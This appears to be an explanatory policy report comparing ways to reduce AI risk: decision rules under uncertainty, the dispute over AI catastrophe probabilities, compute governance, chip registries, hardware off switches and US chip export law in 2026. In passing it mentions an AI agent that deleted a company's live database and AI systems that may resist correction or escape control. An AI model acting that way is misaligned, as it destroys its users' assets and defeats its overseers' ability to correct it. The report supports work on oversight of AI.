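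Breadth looks much better against a fixed minimum than against the best available alternative. The RAND book defines a robust strategy as one with small regret over a wide range of futures, judged by several sets of values. In the invented example, research and reporting both come within 3 points of the best choice in three of the four cases, while the chip restriction does so in two. By this standard, reporting has no advantage over research. If the government instead wants a benefit of at least 2 in every case, only reporting qualifies. The chip restriction reaches that minimum in three cases and research in two.

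An actual analysis would go beyond the count and identify what someone would have to believe to prefer one option to another. The 25% threshold for misalignment is a small example. Two people who disagree about AI can ignore most of their disagreement if they both put the probability of misalignment above 25%, or both put it below, and regard the other sources as equally likely.

The book also recommends adaptive strategies, which change as information arrives. Suppose the government spends half its budget on the reporting duty and keeps the other half until the reports show which source of risk dominates. It then spends the rest on the best measure for that source. The total benefit is 4.5 for misuse, 3.5 for accidents, 6.5 for misalignment and 3 for structure. If the four sources are equally likely, the expected value is about 4.4. The worst result is 3 and the largest regret is 3.5. No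 single measure does better on any of these scores. The reporting duty is useful here mainly for the information it provides, and much less for the 3 points it scores in each column.

That result assumes that the reports arrive in time and that money spent later works just as well, which may not be true of research that takes years. The RAND book also warns that leaders can pretend to be adaptive to put off a hard choice.

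### Applying it to AI

Mengesha applied this thinking to frontier AI safety policies, in which leading developers state what they will do if a model shows dangerous abilities. These policies already contain adaptive triggers, such as a promise to withhold a model until certain protections are ready. But each company sets its triggers internally and sorts them by type of hazard. A model that copied itself out of a laboratory but failed to improve itself further might not fit any of them.

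Mengesha's remedy is a Scenario Response Registry. A public authority would maintain a set of crisis scenarios, and developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority could then look for gaps and contradictions before a crisis. People who disagree about how likely a scenario is can still file plans for it. Mengesha expects problems, such as companies filing plans they do not intend to carry out or cannot, or lobbying to keep awkward scenarios off the list.

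The proposal borrows the stress tests of Robust Decision Making but not its computer model. It does not simulate futures or compare regrets, so it does not show that broad measures perform better than narrow ones across many AI futures. Mengesha also accepts that prevention still dominates expected-value calculations for existential risk, and argues only that some extra effort would now achieve more in coordination and response.

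A post on the forum LessWrong, *tactical and operational exploratory modeling for ai*, goes further and proposes generating thousands of scenarios with existing software and designing policies that do well in almost all of them. This is difficult because it requires a model of how a policy affects outcomes. Water engineers know roughly how rainfall fills a reservoir, but nobody has a comparable model of how a reporting duty affects the chance of losing control of an AI system. The method can handle disagreement between models, but it still needs a few reasonably good ones, and running a poor model thousands of times would not improve it.

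*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) applies similar reasoning to national security. It argues that the United States should prioritize avoiding strategic disaster on the way to artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most mental tasks), whatever course the technology takes, rather than try to win or slow the race to build it.

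### The dispute over AI risk probabilities

An expected value calculation is only as reliable as its probabilities, and some researchers think governments should not use subjective probabilities of AI catastrophe at all. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue this in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They claim a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways.

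An inductive estimate relies on similar past events, as when an insurer uses records of car accidents, but human extinction caused by AI has no close precedent. A deductive estimate relies on a trusted theory. Astronomers can estimate the risk from a giant asteroid because they know how the frequency of impacts falls with size, but no such theory covers technological progress and politics. Forecasters therefore have to rely on their own judgement, and their estimates differ widely. In the late 2022 forecasting tournament mentioned earlier, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more. Among specialists in forecasting, the median was 0.38%, and a quarter gave figures close to zero.

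A good track record does not solve the problem, because it consists mostly of ordinary events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never reports a figure below 1%. That forecaster would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Yet under a common scoring method, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to tell with confidence which forecaster was better.

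Their other objection is about legitimacy. A government that restricts people's freedom owes them a reason, and a forecaster's feeling that the risk is 10% is a poor one, especially when the restriction harms people who would benefit from the technology. RAND had noticed a related problem in climate policy, where interested parties can be expected to choose the subjective probabilities that best support their existing position.

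Bayesians reply that a probability expresses a degree of belief, which people can have about events that happen only once. Scott Alexander defends this view in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024), with examples that include a Mars landing before 2050 and AI destroying humanity. Officials who refuse to state a number still make a judgement about probability. If they choose research over reporting in the invented example, and regard the other three sources as equally likely, they are acting as if the probability of misalignment were above 25%. Stating that figure would make it easier for critics to challenge.

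Narayanan and Kapoor largely accept this in principle, but they object to using such numbers in public policy while the evidence behind them is so poor. In Bayesian terms, the odds of one theory against another after new evidence equal the earlier odds multiplied by how many times more likely that evidence was under the first theory. If the theory that AI will escape control and the theory that institutions will contain it predict the same events this year, the multiplier is 1 and those events don't change the odds. People who started with very different odds will then still disagree, even if nobody has made a mistake. Their odds could still move closer together with evidence on questions where the theories make different predictions, such as whether AI systems resist correction outside artificial tests.

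Another argument for numbers is practical. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) maintains that scenarios without estimates of likelihood and harm cannot support real trade-offs. The European Union's code of practice for the most advanced models asks developers for such estimates. However, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which followed a workshop with 22 experts, finds that existing methods have limited use for frontier AI, so developers who sign the code are promising estimates that nobody yet knows how to produce well.

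A possible compromise is to improve the scenarios before attaching numbers to them, since people cannot assign probabilities to harms they have not imagined. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes that one group write detailed accounts of possible catastrophes and that insurance underwriters, working independently, estimate how likely and how costly each would be. Independence matters because people who have just invented a vivid disaster may be poor judges of its likelihood. American terrorism insurers already do part of the underwriters' job. In 2024 the government asked them to estimate their losses from an imaginary radioactive car bomb at a particular street corner in Atlanta. Underwriters would still lack loss records for AI, so their figures would be better organised judgements rather than a new kind of evidence.

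The dispute matters less for choosing between measures than for deciding how drastic policy should be. If every kind of AI catastrophe were ten times less likely than people think, the expected benefits of equally costly measures would all shrink tenfold, and their ranking would stay the same because it depends on the relative likelihood of the sources. But a measure with heavy side effects may be worthwhile at a risk of 10% and absurd at 0.01%.

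Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that are compatible with many estimates of the risk and helpful on balance even if it is negligible. In effect, they add a fifth column to the table, for a world in which AI threatens no catastrophe. A reporting duty might still help there by revealing ordinary faults, while a chip restriction would mostly be a burden. They also oppose restrictions on AI development because they think these would probably increase existential risk. One reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to be confident that restrictions would raise it. The reader also asked whether policies shouldn't also help on balance if the risk is high. Testing policies only against a negligible risk would be as one-sided as testing them only against a large one.

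### When a rule favours breadth

Maximin, applied to benefits, favours a measure that helps in every case, however little it helps, so it is a poor basis for a general preference for breadth. Expected value favours the broad measure when no source of risk is likely enough to justify a specialised one, and then only because the broad measure's expected total benefit is larger.

The case for breadth is stronger when a cautious decision-maker knows little about which source of risk dominates, but it also depends on how effective the broad measure is. With half the evidence missing, reporting is certain to be worth 3, while research could be worth as little as 2.2. If reporting were worth only 2 whichever source dominated, even a very cautious government should choose research, because research would be worth at least 2.2.

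Minimax regret and Robust Decision Making both favor hedging, but a portfolio of measures or an adaptive plan can often hedge better than one broad measure. A single broad measure is therefore most valuable when a government can pass only one law, cannot divide its effort, and does not expect to learn much before it has to act.

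## How governing computing power could reduce each kind of risk

Heim claims that compute governance addresses several risks at once. For this to be true, every step from controlling chips to preventing harm has to work. Some of these steps are reliable, while others depend on agreements or technology that do not exist yet.

### Why chips are easier to control than data or algorithms

The standard case for compute governance starts from the fact that someone has to make, ship, install and power a chip, whereas datasets, algorithms and trained models are files that people can copy and send almost for free. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that compute has four properties that make it governable.

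Detectability means that large AI projects are hard to hide. Training a leading model often takes thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that draws a lot of power. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), an engineering review of proposals in this field, reports that infrared images can reveal an undeclared data centre by its heat. But heat and power use alone do not show whether the machines are training an AI model or simulating the climate.

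Excludability means it is possible to keep someone from using the chips. A manufacturer can refuse to sell them, and a cloud company can close an account.

Compute is quantifiable, so regulators can write rules based on its amount. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required cloud companies to report clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second. At full speed, a cluster of that size would reach the European threshold in 10²⁵ ÷ 10²⁰ = 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours. Because the amount of compute measures the effort put into a model rather than its danger, it is better suited to deciding which models to examine more closely than to judging them.

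The last property is a concentrated supply chain. As of 2023, the Taiwanese company TSMC dominated production of the most advanced chips, and Samsung and Intel were the only other manufacturers at that level. All three rely on machines from the Dutch company ASML to print the finest circuits. A government with influence over a few companies can therefore affect most of the world's supply of these chips.

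Sastry and colleagues think these properties can strengthen three capacities of government:

- Visibility is the ability to track who is developing and using advanced AI. Governments could require reports of large training runs, keep an international chip registry, or monitor the type of work a data centre does without reading customers' data.
- Allocation is influence over which systems people build, when, and who builds them. A government could subsidise compute for beneficial projects, redistribute it within or between countries, change the overall pace of progress, or join other states in one very large project.
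- Enforcement is the ability to make people comply with rules. Possible methods include limiting the connections between chips so that nobody can join them into a huge cluster, disabling chips remotely, and requiring several parties to approve a risky training run.

The paper's 19 authors disagree about which of these methods would be desirable. Visibility reduces a risk only when someone acts on the information, so it helps to trace how that would happen for each source of risk.

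### Misuse: refusing chips to dangerous projects

For compute controls to prevent misuse, four things have to be true:

1. The harmful project needs more computing power than the people behind it already have.
2. They have to buy chips or rent access to them.
3. A seller, cloud company or government finds out who they are or what they are doing.
4. It turns them away, and they cannot get the same computing power elsewhere.

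The weakest assumption is that the project needs a lot of computing power. Criminals can imitate an official's voice without training a leading model. Sastry and colleagues accept that small, specialised models can also be dangerous, and that governments probably need other tools for them. Compute controls therefore work best against large organisations and states that want to build or run the most capable systems.

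Identifying a dangerous customer is also difficult, because a chip's location doesn't show who is using it. Tech Policy Press gives the example of a chip in Singapore, which might be running cloud services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. Rules that make cloud companies check their customers' identity, owners and purpose would help, but a customer can split a project between providers. Ansari cites a RAND analysis of BLOOM, a language model whose training took 5.8 × 10²³ operations. In theory, its developers could have disguised the work as 58 separate jobs of 10²² operations each. No single provider would have seen anything unusual, so providers would have to share information to detect the project.

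### Accidents: using compute to decide what to test

Compute governance could reduce the risk of accidents mostly by drawing attention to faults. For example, a developer's report of a large training run could trigger tests that reveal a fault, which the developer then fixes before release. If the developer refuses to fix it, a cloud company could withhold computing power until the developer complies.

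The European rules cover part of this chain by requiring developers whose models cross the threshold to assess and mitigate systemic risks and report serious incidents. Withholding access is technically easy, since cloud companies already suspend accounts for other reasons. But a customer can move to a provider in a country with looser rules, and a company with its own data centre has no provider that could cut it off.

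Governing compute is weakest at finding the faults that cause accidents. Many accidents depend on how people use a system, which the size of its training run does not reveal. The agent that deleted a company's live database in 2025 had access to that database, and Uber's engineers had switched off their car's emergency brake. A report on training compute would not have revealed either fact. A high compute threshold also excludes small models, even when a hospital or power company depends on them. Compute helps a regulator with limited staff choose which developers to examine first, but the quality of the examination matters more.

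### Misalignment: finding the largest runs and stopping them

Governing compute is a more natural tool against misalignment, at least if the most dangerous systems come from the largest training runs, which need many chips in data centres that governments can find. But the authorities would have to know where the runs were, notice signs that a system was pursuing aims of its own, decide to halt the runs, and enforce the halt everywhere before the system was beyond their control.

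The decision to stop is the weakest step. A regulator may know exactly how much compute a run used and still know nothing about the resulting model's aims. Uuk and colleagues rated the existing evidence on loss of control only "weakly plausible", and a government is unlikely to shut down its most valuable companies on evidence of that quality, especially if a rival state carries on.

Stopping new training also leaves existing models in operation. If one of those is the problem, the authorities also have to control the chips that run it. Even a successful stop would only gain time, because researchers would still have to learn how to give a system the aims they intended.

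### Structure: three routes that can conflict

Compute governance could reduce structural risk by helping states verify agreements, slowing a race, or spreading access. A measure that serves one of these aims may set back another.

If several states agreed to limit the size of training runs, inspectors would count each state's chips, check how they had been used, and detect any cheating early enough for the other states to respond. Supporters often compare this with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which tracks declared nuclear material and inspects the sites that hold it. Checking how the chips had been used is the weakest part of the plan, because establishing what a cluster computed without learning military or commercial secrets is harder than weighing uranium.

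Limits on computing power slow a race only if they bind all the leading competitors. Restricting one competitor may encourage the others to use their lead, and it gives the restricted state a reason to make its own chips. Ansari cites a game-theoretic model by Yoon and colleagues in which very strict export controls backfire by speeding up the rival's innovation, while very lenient ones allow persistent evasion. That result comes from a model, but China has invested heavily in its own chip industry. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) describes the Chinese government's objections to new American restrictions in July.

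Publicly funded compute could let universities, small companies and poorer countries build and study advanced systems, so that fewer people depend on a few firms. It could also add competitors to the AI race and give more people a chance to misuse the technology. The policy is therefore most likely to fail in the choice of recipients. Limiting the fund to safety research would avoid most of this problem but do less to spread economic power.

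### Six instruments against four sources of risk

The table applies this reasoning to six instruments, on the assumption that each works as intended. The ratings are judgements, not measurements. "Mixed" means the instrument could reduce the risk in one way and increase it in another.

| Instrument | Misuse | Accidents | Misalignment | Structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting of large training runs | Little: criminals will not file reports | Some: shows which models to test, but not how people will use them | Some: shows where the largest runs are, but stops none of them | Some: shows a government how fast its own companies are racing, though rival states may not trust the figures |
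| Chip registry | Some: reveals missing chips, but not what people do with them | Little: a careless owner looks the same as a careful one | Some: shows who has enough chips for a very large run | Some: gives states an agreed count from which to negotiate |
| Export control | Strong against hostile states and groups abroad, none at home | Little: careless domestic developers keep their chips | Some: fewer places can build the most capable systems | Mixed: holds back one competitor but may intensify the race |
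| Verification built into hardware | Some: makes a forbidden run harder to disguise | Some: could prove that a developer ran a required test | Some: could prove that a run stayed below an agreed limit | Strong: lets rivals check one another without seeing secrets |
| Publicly funded compute | Slight harm: more people can build capable systems | Some: outside researchers can look for faults | Some: pays for alignment research | Mixed: spreads access but may add competitors |
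| A capacity to halt | Some: stops large projects but not small ones | Some: can suspend a faulty system in a large data centre | Strong: buys time if governments act early enough | Mixed: can end a race, but gives great power to whoever controls it |

No instrument is strong in more than one column, and none is strong against accidents. Only verification built into hardware helps in every column, with no "mixed" or harmful entries, but engineers cannot yet build most of it to the standard that an agreement between rivals would require.

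Compute governance is therefore broad mainly as a category. Governments adopt particular measures within it, such as an export rule or a reporting duty, and should credit each measure only with the benefits in its own row. An official who defends an export control on the ground that compute governance also prevents accidents is crediting the control with a different policy's benefit.

Several of the instruments are also more useful together. A government cannot halt training runs that it does not know about, so being able to halt them depends on reporting or a registry. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, similarly recommends combining location checks with a central registry. Governments will therefore often have to choose between packages of measures, and the benefits of a package have to justify the drawbacks of everything in it.

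### The proposal for an off switch

The most ambitious proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that considers human extinction the likely result of building superhuman AI soon. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) propose that countries first build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to monitor dangerous AI development and restrict it on demand. Countries would later use it to begin a "Halt", a worldwide moratorium on building and deploying the most advanced systems. The moratorium would last until researchers were justifiably confident that work could resume without a catastrophe, which might take decades.

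Barnett and Scher support the Off Switch because they fear misaligned AI, but they argue that sceptics should also want the ability to monitor AI development and enforce limits, since it would help against terrorism, geopolitical instability and other disruption. Someone can support building this ability without wanting to use it now.

They rate their plan, the Off Switch and Halt, and three other scenarios on the risks of loss of control, misuse, war and "lock-in" (a harmful state of affairs that becomes permanent, such as a stable global dictatorship). They rate the Off Switch and Halt low for the first three risks and medium for lock-in. Light regulation, which is close to the present situation, is high for loss of control and misuse and medium for the other two. A race by the US government to build advanced AI and dominate its development is low for misuse but high for everything else.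 The last scenario, in which states slow one another down by threatening sabotage, is low for misuse, medium for loss of control and lock-in, and high for war.

The Off Switch and Halt is the broadest option on these ratings, but the ratings apply to a world in which countries have already coordinated. Barnett and Scher list "difficult to implement" and "not a complete strategy" among its drawbacks, and neither changes the risk ratings. A government deciding whether to attempt the plan would also need to know what happens if the attempt fails halfway, such as when only some countries stop. The ratings also have no column for ordinary accidents. Carelessness that leads to catastrophe counts as misuse, and smaller failures do not appear.

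The plan leaves many practical questions open. Barnett and Scher's agenda lists about 400 research questions across all the scenarios, including how to persuade different governments to take part, which features an Off Switch needs, and which chips inspectors would have to watch after a halt began.

### What engineers can build now

Ansari reviewed 20 mechanisms for governing AI through hardware and rated how ready each one was in April 2026. Seven monitor how people use compute, six verify claims about its use, and seven enforce rules. Some have more than one rating because a simple version is ready and a more secure one is not.

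| Readiness | Examples |
|---|---|
| Deployable now | Cloud billing records, monitoring of power use, physical inspections, export controls, required reports of training runs |
| Near term: needs engineering but no basic research | Identity checks on cloud customers, chip registries, location checks by software |
| Needs research and development | Counting operations on the chip, proving how a developer trained a model, off-switches inside chips |
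| Speculative | Training runs that start only when several parties approve them cryptographically, limits on connections built into chips |

The tools that are ready mostly help a government supervise companies that cooperate. For example, software can recognise AI training from signs such as power use and network traffic. In tests across ten types of model, it was right 95% of the time, but nobody has systematically tested it against people who try to disguise their work. There is also no published false-alarm rate for power monitoring.

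Location checks for chips are close to ready. A trusted server sends a chip a coded question and measures how long the answer takes. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 600 kilometres in two thousandths of a second. The signal has to travel there and back, so a chip that answers a server in Singapore within that time must be within 300 kilometres of it and cannot be in China. A smuggler can delay the answer, but this only makes the chip look farther away. To make it look closer, someone would have to answer in the chip's place, for example by stealing its secret key. Ansari cites an estimate by Brass and Aarne that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

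Proving what a chip has been doing is much harder. One approach uses a sealed area of the chip that can sign a statement about the program the chip ran. Nvidia's H100 already has this feature, but as of April 2026 it did not work across many chips at once, and leading developers train models on hundreds or thousands of chips. In another approach, the developer saves copies of the model during training so that an inspector can repeat short sections of the training and check that the results match. Researchers have not yet shown how to make this both efficient and secure enough for a treaty.

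Petrie has produced the most detailed design for a chip that can be switched off. Thousands of small security blocks would each control a piece of the chip's essential circuitry. Each block would have an allowance of computation and would stop working when it ran out, unless an authority renewed the allowance with a coded licence. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use fewer than 400 million, which is less than 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. However, Ansari doubts that such small blocks leave enough room for protection against physical attacks, such as disturbing the voltage at the moment a block checks its licence.

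How secure these devices must be depends on the opponent. A company trying to avoid licence costs will mostly look for software flaws, which existing methods can largely address. A state can take a chip apart in a laboratory, but doing this to thousands of chips would be too expensive. The greater danger from states is a weakness secretly added at the factory, which would affect every chip in a production run. Ansari concludes that a treaty needs chips on which tampering leaves evidence for inspectors to find later, not chips that nobody can tamper with.

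These mechanisms may also arrive too late. Ansari cites an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that leading chip companies would need between 18 months and four years to develop them fully, and that the new chips would take another four years to spread widely enough. If the companies had started at the end of 2026, governments could not rely on the mechanisms until some time between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Barnett and Scher think AI systems smarter than the smartest humans might arrive in the 2020s or 2030s. A halt in the next few years would therefore depend on cruder methods, such as stopping chip sales, closing cloud accounts and inspecting data centres. These methods are ready, but they require the cooperation of every state with a large stock of chips.

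### The law at the end of 2026

Export control has advanced furthest in law of the six instruments. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but it loosened this policy in January 2026, when it began to consider some sales case by case instead of presuming that it would refuse them. Fox Business' *Trump administration greenlights Nvidia AI chip exports to China* reports that the government would take a 25% fee on sales of Nvidia's H200. The fee raises money but does not control how buyers use the chips. Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell and Rubin chips remained off limits, according to Newsday.

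A rule that took effect on November 19 tightened the government's controls again. Chinese companies that could not buy advanced chips had still been able to rent them in other countries. Now a data centre using these chips needs a licence if it provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule also requires licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for companies based in the United States. The rule closes a gap in the misuse chain but has little to do with accidents, because a customer's access depends on where it or its parent is based rather than on how carefully it works.

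Congress may go further. On December 3, 2026 the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, backed adding a group of chip bills to the annual defence bill, as Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reported. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the measures have a good chance of becoming law, although they had not done so by early December. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, describes the three bills:

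- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. It would also give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips.
- The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced AI chips sent abroad.
- The MATCH Act would restrict the sale and servicing of chipmaking machines, and give allied countries 150 days to adopt matching controls.

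The Chip Security Act responds to large-scale smuggling. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) reports an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. The estimate is uncertain because researchers have to infer the total from known cases. Even so, it is hard to reconcile with researcher Haydn Belfield's assessment, cited by Ansari, that most experts consider the diversion small and insignificant. Smuggled chips are also beyond the reach of registries, treaty inspectors and orders to halt. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) concludes that people will get around "any single point of control".

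Researchers at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, compared ways to locate exported chips. Tavenner's interview with one of them, Jacob Feldgoise, summarises the results. Only physical inspections and timed signals were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. The team then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timed signals did. The researchers still recommend inspections as a supplement to timed signals, particularly to follow up a suspicious result.

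The Chip Security Act may not require either method. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who has no legal training, examines the version that a House committee passed in March 2026. That version gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism and lets it choose among several kinds, including "periodic" on-site audits. Rehman points out that inspections have to be random or at very short notice, or the owner can move the evidence before the inspectors arrive.

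The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the act, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him that the company could meet these requirements. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the representatives never put this in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

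Nvidia has since begun its own large trial of location checks. On November 30 it announced that "neoclouds" (newer companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The system covers more than 100,000 chips and estimates their location from server data and signal delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Nvidia didn't say when the requirement would begin. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites CSET's finding that location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is usually enough to tell which country a chip is in, but location checks don't show what model someone is training on it. Such a trial helps enforce export controls but brings an agreement between states only slightly closer.

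Reporting requirements are weaker than they were in 2024. The European threshold is in force, but the American reporting order ended in January 2025, and Britain relies on developers to volunteer their models for testing. Ansari found that none of the three jurisdictions had an independent technical way to check the figures developers report.

The ability to halt computing has the least support in law. None of the three American bills would require chips that a government can switch off. Nvidia opposes the idea, and argued in August 2025 that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" because hackers could use them too (Export Compliance Daily, 2025). Someone worried mainly about misaligned AI could answer that a vulnerable switch is better than none, but someone worried mainly about sabotage or misuse might see the same switch as a new danger.

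## Who is controlled, by whom and why

People with different worries about AI can all support compute governance while wanting it to restrain different parties. Someone who fears terrorists wants to keep chips from suspicious customers, while someone who fears runaway systems wants to limit the largest training runs, even when a law-abiding company conducts them. This is the main objection to counting compute governance as a broad measure.

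| Main worry | Whom to restrain | Who would run the controls | What would count as failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Criminals, suspicious customers and hostile states | A national security or export agency, helped by cloud companies | A dangerous buyer obtains chips |
| Accidents | Leading developers, and companies that use AI carelessly | A domestic safety regulator | A faulty system goes into use without proper tests |
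| Misalignment | The largest training runs, whoever owns them | A body able to inspect and halt projects in every major state | One very large run continues unseen |
| Structure | Dominant firms and governments, including whoever runs the controls | Several institutions that can check one another | The controls make one firm or state more powerful |

A large American developer has a different role in each row. It helps prevent misuse by screening its customers, but it is also among the companies that could do the most damage by releasing an untested system. If the concern is misalignment, its biggest training run may have to stop however careful its staff are. If the concern is concentrated power, its size is already a problem. Few other organisations can afford training runs this large. Belfield (2025) points out in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that regulating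 these runs means regulating the largest technology companies, perhaps five to ten in all. The American government's role also changes, because it enforces the rules against hostile buyers but would itself have to be bound by an agreement to prevent a race.

One law can restrain several groups, so different targets need not conflict. A problem arises when a measure restrains one group but leaves another free or makes it stronger. A chip registry, which only records who has which chips, is an example.

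### A chip registry and its five design choices

Sastry and colleagues describe a registry to which manufacturers, sellers and resellers would report every transfer of an advanced AI chip. Each chip would get a physical identifier at the factory, and auditors could check the registry to find missing chips and decide who is liable. How to add the identifier cheaply without damaging the chip is still an open question. The rest of the technical work looks manageable, since *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that a registry of chip owners and locations could be ready in less than a year.

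The political choices are harder. The next table lists what someone with each worry would probably prefer, inferred from the worry itself. Real people hold mixtures of these views.

| Design choice | Misuse | Accidents | Misalignment | Structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who keeps it? | The national export agency | A domestic safety regulator | An international body | An independent body, or several keepers at once |
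| Who can read it? | Investigators and allied agencies | Safety inspectors | Every state in the agreement | Courts and legislators, with totals open to the public |
| Whom does it cover? | Foreign buyers and resellers | Developers and large operators at home | Every large stock of chips in the world | The biggest owners, including governments |
| Who is exempt? | Trusted domestic firms, allies and the military | Owners too small to build advanced systems | Nobody with enough chips for a dangerous run | Small firms and universities, but no government |
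| What triggers action? | A missing or misplaced chip | A developer acquires enough chips for a very large run | A cluster exceeds an agreed limit | One owner's share grows too large, or the keeper abuses the records |

Coverage is the easiest choice to reconcile, because a wide registry includes everything in a narrow one. The American Chip Security Act is narrow. The text Rehman quotes applies to chips exported, re-exported or transferred "to or within a foreign country", so it doesn't cover chips that stay in American data centres. That is enough to catch smugglers, but it misses the domestic facilities of the leading American developers.

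*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes much wider coverage. All owners of AI chips would register with a central regulator, and so might data centres that have no AI chips now but could install them later. The threshold could be one megawatt of power use, enough for about 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Older chips would have to be included too, because, as *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) warns, a developer could combine registered chips with older, unregistered ones and exceed a legal threshold without the regulator noticing. Wider coverage is in principle no worse for people worried about misuse, but it would take longer to negotiate and would lead many domestic owners to oppose it.

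Several triggers can also use the same records. The Chip Security Act, as introduced, would require exporters to report credible evidence of diversion, tampering or unauthorised use, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership* from CSIS, a Washington think tank. A domestic company's lawful purchase of enough chips for an enormous training run involves none of these, but a legislature could add it as another trigger.

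The difficulty is that a missing chip leads to an investigation, whereas an oversized cluster might lead to a forced halt. In its earlier work on location checks, the think tank IAPS noted that regulators might one day use location data to lock chips remotely or slow them down, once chips had the necessary mechanisms. A registry that someone supported to catch smugglers could then become part of a system for shutting chips down.

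Nearly everyone can agree to exempt gamers and small laboratories, though smugglers might respond by buying in small lots. The views conflict over military data centres. Sastry and colleagues observe that governments may be particularly sensitive about disclosing these facilities, and a security agency would want its own exempted. But an agreement to limit training runs has to cover them, because a government could otherwise move a forbidden run to a military site. Separate inspection rules for military sites might help, if rival armed forces would accept them.

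People disagree even more sharply about who should keep track of the chips. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (2026) recommends that one entity be responsible for knowing where each exported chip should be, even after several resales. That entity could be the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that administers export controls, the chip designers, or a trusted third party. To avoid conflicts of interest, CSET would have a third party certified by BIS run the servers that check locations. This addresses the worry that a company would have to police its own customers, but Beijing would still see a contractor certified by the American government as under American control. The auditors also have yet to be found, and IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* notes that no system for accrediting them exists.

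*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes an international body instead. Its inspectors would make surprise visits and compare the registry with factory output, customs documents and the purchase records of large cloud companies. A rival state could trust such a registry more, but American officials would have to open the records of American companies to foreign inspectors. National registries could report only totals to the international body, but then each state would have to trust the others' totals without seeing the records behind them, which the inspections were supposed to avoid.

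Deciding who may read the registry raises the same problem. Investigators want secrecy because smugglers could learn from a published registry which chips the authorities had lost track of. Spies, and in wartime enemy forces, could learn where the most valuable data centres are. Yet states that cannot see the figures will guess them. Sastry and colleagues recall the "missile gap" of the Cold War, when mistaken estimates of Soviet missiles created political pressure for a larger American arsenal. Publishing totals while restricting the details would give voters and legislators figures to check, but it would not satisfy a rival that suspects the totals are false.

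One national registry could serve both people worried about misuse and people worried about accidents, with modest changes to include domestic owners and let safety inspectors see the records. People worried about misalignment, and many of those worried about a race between states, need a registry that someone else keeps and different people can read.

Belfield thinks that one kind of registry could grow into the other. The proposed "Secure Chips Agreement", modelled on the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, would begin with chip identifiers and a registry. Random audits and security features on the chips would come later, and the system would eventually support an international inspectorate. Only states with approved regulation of advanced AI could import the best chips. Nuclear controls also took decades to build, so starting small is reasonable. The obstacle is that the early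 registry was meant to catch the state whose membership matters most later. The plan is more plausible if the exporting countries register their own chips from the beginning.

### Export controls restrain a rival and spare the leaders

On nearly all five choices, American export controls favour people who worry about misuse by foreign powers. The Commerce Department runs the system and reads the records. The controls cover foreign buyers, leave American companies mostly unrestricted, and depend heavily on where a buyer has its headquarters. They do not require American developers to test models or limit the size of training runs.

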